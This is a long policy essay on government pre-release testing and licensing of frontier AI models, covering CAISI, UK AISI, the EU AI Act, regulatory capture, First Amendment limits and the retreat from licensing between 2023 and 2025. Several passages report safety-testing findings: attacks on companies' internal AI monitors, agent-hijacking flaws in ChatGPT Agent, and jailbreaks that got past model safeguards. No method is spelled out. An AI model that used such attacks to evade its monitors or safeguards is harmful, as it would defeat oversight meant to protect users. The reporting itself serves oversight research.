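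CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, but its agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. These experts may know things about weapons that the company and most of CAISI's staff are not allowed to know.

UK AISI sometimes gets access to more than the model. In July 2026, it described what it had learned from attacking the monitors AI companies use internally to watch their systems. When AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, along with models that comply with any request and the written reasoning of the programs that check for misuse.

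No American or British law sets how much time testers get. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the executive order of June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, but not to build a new one on the scale of Zero Energy, which took UK AISI five months. If a model has a dangerous ability that nobody expected, testers may not have enough time to measure it.

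The developer and the government see the results, but the public often does not. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that when the American programme expanded in May, the administration did not disclose the details of its agreements or any controls it expected to impose after a bad result. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. In the same month, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

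CAISI's page on the NIST website lists work published since then, including draft guidance and an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Recent entries about particular models all concern Chinese ones, most of which cannot be recalled because anyone can download them. The public can read little about the American models that CAISI sees before release.

### What companies changed

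The best public evidence that these tests lead to fixes comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each described their work with the two institutes in September 2025.

That July, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker could have combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

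CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent mainly to learn how the system worked, and attacked the released version later. An approval agency that relied on this pre-release testing might well have approved the product with both flaws.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI made engineering changes in response to some and used others to retrain the programs that detect dangerous requests. After government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguard system, because blocking one disguise would have left the underlying weakness in place.

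These are real improvements, and the testers achieved them without legal power. But both companies chose which cases to publicise, and neither mentioned postponing a release. A company has good reason to fix a security flaw when the repair takes a day. It is much less clear what OpenAI would have done if the repair had taken three months and a competitor was about to release a similar product.

In an earlier, less satisfying case, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in late 2024 and found that publicly known jailbreaks usually got past its built-in safeguards. They published this in November, about a month after Anthropic released the model. The institutes noted that other models had similar weaknesses. This made the finding less alarming for Anthropic's customers, but it also shows how easily a company could accept a bad result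 when its competitors had the same problem.

### Late, partial and missing tests

Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading AI companies had not given UK AISI access to their models before release, five months after the British government had announced an understanding on pre-release testing. One of Anthropic's founders told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

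Access has improved since then, but the American government can still be caught by surprise. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, describes how another company found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The export control directive that the government then issued, which took the model offline in June, did not come from the testing programme.

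Other agencies may lack access to a model even when CAISI has it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and other essential systems, still lacked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. An early warning is of limited use if the people who must prepare for attacks cannot examine the model.

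For Chinese models, testing usually starts after release. CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The result helps governments judge how soon attackers will have such abilities, but it comes too late for anyone to fix the model before release.

CAISI also has little money for its job. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. IFP counts about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million federal technology loan. ABC News uses the $10 million figure, about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget.

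The administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). A bill that the House science committee advanced in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits spending. In early December the government was running on a temporary funding law due to expire on the 11th, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the 2027 funding levels as unsettled.

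IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, for everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The larger budget would cover measuring models and advising other agencies. A body that also had to decide applications and defend its refusals in court would need more.

Leadership has been another problem. The government hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs CAISI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

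Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hope that the White House's attention will bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but a tester with no legal power depends heavily on people believing its findings, so being seen as political would hurt it more than it would hurt an agency that can block a model.

### How a finding can matter without a veto

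If CAISI warned Northfield in August about a worse attack and the company released Larch unchanged, the finding could still have consequences.

Publicity could drive customers away from Northfield. A hospital that reads about the attack might choose another model or demand stronger protection before buying. This works only if somebody publishes the result in time and in enough detail for buyers to understand it. Too much detail would help criminals, so a tester might reasonably announce how serious the flaw is and keep the method secret.

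The finding could also matter in court. If criminals use Larch against the hospital in November, the hospital's lawyers can point out that Northfield received a warning three months earlier. That is much stronger evidence of carelessness than a general claim that AI is dangerous. But the lawyers have to learn about the warning, and a company that expects to be sued may prefer not to invite testers.

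The government can also refuse to buy a model, which requires no licensing law. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI through a service called USAi. But the threat of losing federal sales is modest for most developers. If the federal government provided 2% of Northfield's revenue, losing it for a year would cost about as much as a week without any sales. Northfield might accept that loss rather than delay Larch by a month.

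Test results can also help Congress write a better law, although one passed two years later would do nothing about Larch. The results could show which dangers are real and supply the pass marks that the American approval proposals lack. IFP notes that companies keep much of what they know about frontier models secret, and that briefings to policymakers are infrequent and often sanitised. Reliable government measurements would help correct that.

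### The comparison in numbers

A simple calculation can show when the power to block a release is worth having. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how many frontier models are dangerous or how often a test would identify them.

Suppose companies want to release 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A test catches eight of the dangerous models (80%) but also wrongly flags nine of the 90 safe ones (10%). If the law stops every flagged model, this "gate" blocks the eight dangerous models and delays the nine safe ones.

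If the same test only produces warnings, and developers heed half of them, it stops four dangerous models and delays 4.5 safe ones. The gate stops four more dangerous models but also wrongly delays 4.5 more safe ones. It is the better choice if a dangerous release does more than 1.125 times (4.5 ÷ 4) as much harm as a wrongful delay.

That condition is easy to meet. If delaying a safe model costs $50 million, the gate is worthwhile when a dangerous release would do more than about $56 million of damage.

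The result is very different if dangerous models are rare. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the same test has an 80% chance of catching it and wrongly flags, on average, about 100 of the 999 safe models.

| | 10 dangerous models in 100 | 1 dangerous model in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: dangerous models stopped | 8 | 0.8 |
| Gate: safe models delayed | 9 | 99.9 |
| Informing test: dangerous models stopped | 4 | 0.4 |
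| Informing test: safe models delayed | 4.5 | 49.95 |
| Cost of a dangerous release, relative to a wrongful delay, above which the gate is better | 1.125 | About 125 |

If each delay costs $50 million, a dangerous release would now have to cause more than about $6.2 billion of damage to justify letting a test block releases. An engineered pandemic would easily exceed that, but a wave of convincing scam emails might not. This is a good reason to allow blocking only for a few severe dangers, as the 2024 Senate bill did.

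If a share *p* of models is dangerous, and the test catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the break-even ratio is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*s* × *p*). When developers heed more warnings, a gate makes less difference, but the break-even ratio stays the same. If they heeded 90% in the first example, the gate would stop only 0.8 more dangerous models and cause only 0.9 more delays, so the ratio would still be 1.125.

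The rate of false alarms matters much more. If a second, more careful test cut that rate from 10% to 1% without missing additional dangerous models, the ratio in the rare case would fall from about 125 to about 12.5. An agency that expects few dangerous models should therefore spend much of its money on rechecking flagged models.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes that developers heed true and false warnings equally often. But developers know their own models well and may be able to tell which warnings are false. Suppose they heed 75% of the true warnings and 25% of the false ones. In the first example, the informing test then stops six dangerous models and delays 2.25 safe ones. The gate would stop two more dangerous models and delay 6.75 more safe ones, so the ratio of added delays to added stops would triple to about 3.4.

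The opposite pattern is also plausible, because the most serious problems may be the most expensive to fix. A company might then act on the trivial warnings and dispute the rest. With the percentages reversed, the gate would stop six more dangerous releases and add only 2.25 wrongful delays, so it could be worthwhile even if a dangerous release did less than half as much harm as a wrongful delay.

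The calculation also assumes that both tests are equally good. A company that fears a veto may share less with the testers. It might withhold the version of the model without safeguards, or stop volunteering odd results that its own staff noticed. If this cut the gate's catch rate from 80% to 50%, the gate would stop five dangerous models and the informing test would still stop four, so the ratio would rise to 4.5 extra delays per extra stop. If the catch rate fell to 40%, both systems would stop four dangerous models, but the gate would delay twice as many safe ones.

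This is probably the best argument for informing tests. OpenAI gave UK AISI unusually deep access in 2025, and it would be a loss if companies' lawyers ended such arrangements. But an approval law can make access compulsory and punish companies that hide results. As Sexton points out, AI companies can leave the current voluntary system whenever they like. A tester that knows this may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding.

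Companies may also ignore a tester who cannot block a release. If they acted on just 10% of warnings, a test that only informs them would stop 0.8 of the ten dangerous models on average, and a test that can block releases would stop 7.2 more. The share of warnings they act on could change quickly. A company might act on nearly every warning while it is ahead of its competitors, then start ignoring them when it falls behind.

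The power to block a release would also change which models companies submit for testing. As with new drugs, a company that expects a refusal may fix or abandon a product before applying. The calculation includes only blocked models, so it leaves out this benefit, as well as the loss of good models that small companies never build because they cannot afford the approval process.

Two of the ten dangerous models pass the test in either system. Neither the power to block a release nor a warning that developers usually heed would stop those two, so someone has to be able to act after release.

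### Europe's power to act afterwards

The European Union has given its regulator that power. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer does not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, or of knowing that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

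The Commission can demand documents and access to the model, including its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation gives it serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can call for safeguards. It can also ask the developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding instead of ordering a withdrawal.

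This gives the Commission more power than a tester like CAISI but less than an approval agency. Northfield could release Larch in Europe in September without waiting for a decision. But if the Commission's experts found the worst attack in October, Northfield could not treat the finding as advice, and the Commission could act before criminals attacked a hospital.

The delay is the main weakness. If the Commission acted on every warning in the earlier example of 100 models, but took three months to do it, it would eventually remove the same eight dangerous models as the gate. If each of those would have done its damage evenly over a year on the market, a quarter of the damage would happen before removal, so the result would be about as good as stopping six of them before release. The Commission would also withdraw nine safe models after customers had started to depend on them, which could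 be more disruptive than a delay before launch.

That may be acceptable for harms that build up gradually, but not for a model that could help someone make a pathogen in the first week after its release. If Northfield had published Larch's weights, a recall in December also would not reach the copies people had downloaded.

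## Would licensing protect the public or the companies that hold licences?

The case for requiring approval before release depends on officials using that power to stop dangerous models, and many critics expect them to misuse it. Some think the biggest AI companies would steer the licensing agency against their competitors, and others think a president would use it against companies that had displeased the White House. Lawyers also warn that the US Constitution may not let the government require permission for something so close to speech.

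### Would licences keep rivals out?

The argument about regulatory capture starts with costs that do not depend on a company's size. If an application costs $10 million in tests, documents and lawyers, it adds 1% to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on training a model, but triples the costs of one that spends $5 million. Waiting costs money too. A start-up that spends $4 million a month and has $20 million in the bank would use up 60% of its cash during a three-month review, while an established company could keep selling its existing model.

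Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) think AI licensing could concentrate economic power in a few large companies. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, they cite a study of 63 medicines that put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.14 billion. Drug companies would have to spend part of that on research even if the FDA did not exist. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that "paperwork favors the powerful" and counts university labs and open-source developers among the likely losers.

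The argument also assumes that the agency would depend on the companies for its expertise. Most people who understand frontier models work for a developer or might want to, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the government can hire and keep enough of them. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of "cultural capture", in which officials who mix with the industry's engineers come to accept its habits as normal, even without bribery.

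Companies that already hold licences have a reason to make new ones harder to get. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health-care occupations. They also cite studies in which the quality of care improved after states began licensing health occupations, including midwifery, so a licence can protect both patients and the incomes of licence holders.

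Altman was an obvious target for this suspicion in 2023 because he asked the Senate for a licensing agency while running one of the companies best placed to get a licence. The LessWrong post points out that OpenAI also lobbied the European Union not to classify its GPT models as "high risk", a classification that would have brought stricter duties. That lobbying fits a company that wants rules it can easily meet better than one that wants heavy regulation to keep rivals out.

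In 2026 this criticism is aimed mainly at Amodei. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his requests for rules on all frontier companies have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. On the right, *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue keeps accelerating. On the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Anthropic may well profit from the rules it asks for, which is a good reason to check who would pay for them, but doesn't show that the danger is imaginary or that the rules are bad.

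A high compute threshold would exempt most start-ups. If the law covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the company with the $5 million training budget would not need to apply. A challenger that had just crossed the threshold would still face the full cost of approval with far less revenue than the market leaders, and such challengers are the rivals the leaders have most reason to fear. The agency could help by paying for a smaller company's tests.

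Exempting small companies to protect competition also makes a licensing law more likely to miss a dangerous model from one of them. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licences only for dominant platforms, which it defined by their users and sales. Guha and colleagues object that market power is a poor guide to which company will build the next important model, since OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. They make a similar point about compute, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones.

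A conflict-of-interest rule that barred the agency's engineers from working for an AI company for two years after leaving would give them less reason to please a future employer, but fewer good engineers would take the job. The LessWrong post also recommends publishing the regulator's decisions. This would let rivals and journalists see whether the agency had relaxed a requirement for one applicant, without making recruitment harder.

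The best reply to the capture argument is that large companies have even more control without a licensing law. They write their own safety frameworks, choose many of the outside testers and decide whether a result is good enough. Capture can lead to weak rules, or none, as easily as strict ones. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies use supposedly protective technologies to steer oversight towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

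A company that dominates a licensing agency might be able to make a rival's product illegal, which it could not do by dominating a voluntary standard. Capture is therefore a stronger objection to licensing than to most other rules. It is not decisive against a law that covers few models and allows refusal only on narrow, published grounds. It is much stronger against the broad developer licence in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which would have covered GPT-4 and named no grounds for refusal.

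A licence that controls only release could also help a leading company. In comments published by the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner of CSET said that many of the most worrying risks come from companies' internal use of their models, and that barriers to release would keep outsiders without access for longer. Refusing a licence for Larch would keep it from independent researchers, but Northfield's own engineers could still use it unless the law also covered internal use.

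### Could a president use approval to punish a company?

An official who controls approval can hurt a company just by delaying it. Alder, Northfield's second model, would earn $5 million a day, so each 30 days of delay would cost $150 million. If the standard for approval is vague, the official can always ask for another round of tests. Northfield would then have good reason to offer something in return for approval, such as a change in how Alder answers questions about the president. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that an administration could begin by extracting concessions that serve the public and end by restricting speech.

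In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute commentary, Londoño (2026) predicts that an AI approval agency would punish companies that politicians dislike. Londoño says the FDA has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, and thinks the risk of retaliation is higher for AI because people use it to create expressive content. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, uses the example of the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, and argues that it would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up every commercial release of the company's frontier models.

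But that dispute happened without a licensing law. Noble and McSherry argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026) that the Pentagon violated the First Amendment because the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The government later used export controls against Anthropic's Fable model, even though a recent executive order had explicitly rejected mandatory licensing, as Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) points out. OpenAI also limited the initial launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress. Officials can evidently pressure AI companies already, so the choice is partly between formal and informal power.

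Londoño concedes much of this. Under a vetting law passed by Congress, officials would have to publish their reasoning, hear criticism, allow appeals and stay within the powers Congress had given them. Londoño still considers FDA-style approval "deeply flawed", but calls the White House's informal arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" and wants Congress to replace that arrangement with a statutory system.

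A statute that required the agency to publish its reasons and meet a deadline would give Northfield some protection. Published reasons would help Northfield show that the agency had approved a competitor with similar test results. A deadline would limit the cost of delay but would not make the threat harmless. Even the 90 days that the 2024 Senate bill allowed for a review would cost Northfield $450 million.

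Court review is useful mainly if it is fast. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts the life of many models at 10 to 15 months. If a company won its case after a year, its model might already be obsolete. The ruling could still discourage officials from treating the next applicant the same way, but Northfield would need an expedited hearing to save Alder.

A new statute would also do little good if officials could still use every informal route to block a model. An official with both a licensing law and export controls would have more power than one with export controls alone. Congress could bar the government from using another power to block an approved model for a reason the agency had already rejected, unless it had new evidence. It could also list the permitted grounds for refusing a licence. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy's draft let the judges consider an applicant's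 reputation.

An agency could not easily set up a licensing system by itself. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study that favours restricting dangerous models, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to require new legislation under the "major questions" doctrine, which demands clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The safeguards would therefore depend on what Congress wrote. The fear of political misuse is a strong argument against letting a president grant permission case by case. It is a weaker argument against a statute with narrow grounds and short deadlines, because blocking that statute would leave the informal pressure in place.

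### Does the First Amendment forbid it?

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, the banning of speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing such a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

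The government rarely meets that test. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the judge was right.

Courts treat permit systems somewhat more leniently than outright bans. According to Mark and Scher, a permit system for speech can be constitutional if it sets clear standards, decides promptly, gives applicants access to a court and makes the government justify any refusal. Even so, Castro notes that former national security officials, who must submit their books for review before publication, have spent years fighting delays and restrictions.

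This matters only if an AI model involves speech, and different parts of a model may have different legal status. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training code, which people write, read and discuss, but probably not the weights, since nobody uses trillions of numbers to explain an idea to someone else. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. In a 1999 case about an academic's encryption software, a federal appeals court protected the source code, which people could read, but declined to protect the object code. That decision does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher expect judges to protect a model's text as the speech of the person who uses it, without giving the model any rights.

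Even if weights are not speech, a ban on releasing them could violate someone's rights. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said that a state cannot get around the First Amendment by taxing a newspaper's ink and paper. Readers also have a right to receive information, including from authors who have no rights themselves, such as Aristotle. Answering the same question, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it is not.

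Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character Technologies over the suicide of a teenage boy who had talked to its chatbot (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). The judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, but did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, as *The Listener's First Amendment* points out. The free-speech group FIRE, on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory. The case settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), so it will not produce an appeals ruling. In another suit, a widow argues that free speech does not shield OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT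 helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Those lawsuits are about harm that has already happened. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged regulation more directly by suing over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued, and xAI has appealed. But Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, note that the judge applied a stricter test than courts have traditionally used for disclosure rules, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Courts will probably apply at least as much scrutiny to a rule that forbids a company to release its model without permission.

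### Rules about what a model can do

Supporters of licensing reply that the government would be regulating a dangerous function, not an opinion. Mark and Scher list earlier rulings in which courts upheld a prosecution for exporting nuclear simulation software, a registration rule for sellers of trading programs and restrictions on code for making untraceable guns. The judges disagreed about whether software was speech, but they accepted the rules because of what the software could do.

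The legal test depends on whether a rule is "content-neutral", meaning that it applies regardless of the subject or viewpoint. A content-neutral rule has to be substantially related to an important public interest. A rule that targets particular content normally has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules survive that test. Whether an agency could refuse Larch might therefore depend on its reason:

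| Reason for refusing Larch | Probable legal test | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| It can break into a well-defended network without help | The easier test, if the court sees this as conduct | Fairly good |
| It explains how to make a dangerous pathogen | Possibly the stricter test, because the rule targets certain text | Uncertain, but not hopeless |
| Its answers are offensive or politically biased | The stricter test | Very poor |

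For the pathogen rule, Mark and Scher rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a human rights group from giving legal training to designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that those organisations were about to attack the United States. A court might accept a rule on biological weapons for similar reasons but find the risk of losing control of an AI system too speculative.

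American courts would almost certainly strike down pass marks like China's, which cover discrimination and violations of "socialist core values". The Cato Institute, commenting on a bill about voluntary standards, suggested that Congress could reduce the risk of censorship by keeping duties content-neutral and allowing content to be suppressed only to prevent a short list of catastrophic harms.

xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people, may show how precise such a rule has to be. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt in July 2026, condemned the tools but thought the law far too broad. A legitimate target would not make up for bad drafting in a licensing law either.

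The First Amendment could also shift the burden of proof. FDA-style approval puts that burden on the company, but if courts treated a model's release as speech, they would probably want the government to justify a refusal quickly. A ten-month review would be hard to defend. The 2024 Senate bill comes closer to what courts might accept, because it required its office to find a risk and explain it within a deadline. *Certified Safe*, in which the company must meet every requirement before proceeding, would need more changes.

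Free speech is the only objection that could defeat licensing outright, which would happen if the Supreme Court treated releasing a model like publishing a newspaper. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Court had not ruled on AI output, or even on whether software is speech. Based on the rulings so far, it is more likely that Congress could let an agency block models for a few dangerous abilities but could not require general approval of their output.

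### Who would write the standard?

Some of the remedies conflict. Mark and Scher suggest basing the government's tests on industry standards, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety frameworks, to persuade a court that a rule is narrow. That could work well in court, but it would let two of the largest companies help define what their rivals must prove. If the agency relied on its officials' judgment instead, it would have more freedom to favour or punish an applicant.

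A precise pass mark set by scientists independent of the companies would reduce both problems. Suppose the law let the agency refuse Larch only if the model, with its safeguards on, broke into a specified test network in more than one run out of 100. Northfield could plan for that limit before training, and an official who disliked the company could not change it afterwards. A judge could also see that the rule had nothing to do with the opinions in Larch's output. But somebody would still have to justify one in 100 rather than one in 1,000, and at present the people with the most relevant data work for the companies that would have to pass the test.

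## Why did licensing lose momentum between 2023 and 2025?

Congress never voted on a licensing law for frontier models. The idea lost momentum through separate decisions between October 2023 and December 2025, when a president, the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI, and two governors each settled for something weaker. Most of these decisions came before Donald Trump returned to office, so his election cannot explain them.

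### Reports instead of permission

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, seven weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework. The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start collecting information from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful models with possible military or criminal uses (Federal Register, 2023). Each company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them and how the model performed in red teaming.

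NIST was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The requirement generally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. A cluster just large enough to be reported could in theory perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

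Under this order, Northfield would have told the Commerce Department about Larch before training began, and later sent the department the July results. It could then have released Larch in September without waiting for a reply, because the order gave no official the power to block the release.

Biden probably stopped at reporting partly because he had little legal room to go further. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad powers over private companies for national defence. Days before the first deadlines, tech lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking the use of emergency powers even to require reporting, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, later argued that the president had no authority for some of the order's provisions.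 A 2026 Lawfare discussion with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, made the related point that the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting before release.

A secure licensing system would therefore have needed a law from Congress. This obstacle is documented, but it does not prove that Biden wanted licensing and gave it up for legal reasons. The order left open the possibility of stronger rules by directing the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to oversee the training, release and use of models that might help create weapons of mass destruction.

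### The Senate asks its committees

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, both Democrats, formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The group held three briefings for senators and nine "Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. In May 2024, a month after Romney and his colleagues had sent it a framework for frontier AI, the group published its conclusions in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

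This "roadmap" did not adopt licensing. Its most prominent number was a spending target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. The senators wanted existing laws to apply to AI, with "case-by-case requirements" on high-risk uses where necessary. This was much closer to Montgomery's proposal on behalf of IBM than to what Altman or Marcus had asked for.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024), they encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and to hold back any that failed industry standards. They also saw a need for a framework to decide when evaluation before release should be compulsory. But they left that framework to the Senate's committees, and compulsory evaluation would not by itself require companies to get permission for a model.

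IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the roadmap. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, responded by calling for assessment before release, auditing and "licensure" for the most advanced general-purpose systems. It warned that leaving the details to committees could delay a law until it was too late. Richards (2024), then at the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that many of the recommendations matched what the Chamber had long supported. This shows that business was content with the roadmap, but doesn't establish that business lobbying produced it.

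### California and New York settle on disclosure

The strongest state proposal was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It never included a licensing requirement, but it would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The bill would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to receive developers' safety certifications and issue guidance, but not to approve models.

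In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the division and barred the state's attorney general from seeking penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to stop. Anthropic had asked for both amendments in a July letter. The legislature passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

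Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report proposed a "trust but verify" approach, which became the basis of SB 53, the law he signed exactly a year after the veto. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. It is partly meant to collect evidence for later laws. This addresses a real difficulty, since legislators who act early may choose bad rules and those who wait may act too late. But the approach does not allow the state to hold back a model while it gathers that evidence.

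New York followed a similar course with a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Hochul proposed rewriting nearly all of it to resemble California's law. Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to a compromise that dropped the ban and cut the penalties. New York kept some rules stricter than California's, including a deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days for reporting serious incidents.

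| | Bans release of an unreasonably dangerous model? | Main new state body | Largest penalty for a repeat violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 and vetoed | Yes | Board of Frontier Models | 30% of the cost of the computing used for training |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes | None | $30 million |
| SB 53, as signed in 2025 | No | None for enforcement | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, final version | No | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $3 million |

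The bans the states gave up would have been considerably weaker than licensing. Northfield would have decided for itself whether Larch's remaining risk was unreasonable, and the state would have had to go to court if it disagreed. Still, after the July findings, Northfield's lawyers would have had to consider whether releasing Larch was legal. Under current laws, they mainly have to make sure the company discloses what it found and follows its own published safety framework.

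### Altman before two committees

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Graham asked Altman whether the tools OpenAI was creating should be licensed. Altman answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He also proposed "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed".

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman began his reply, "I think that would be disastrous" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*).

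The two answers conflict less directly than they seem to. Cruz used the word "heavy-handed" in his question, and someone could oppose heavy-handed rules while supporting a narrow licence. Altman also rejected the idea that self-regulation was enough. In Tech Policy Press's own transcript, he tells another senator, "Of course there need to be some guardrails."

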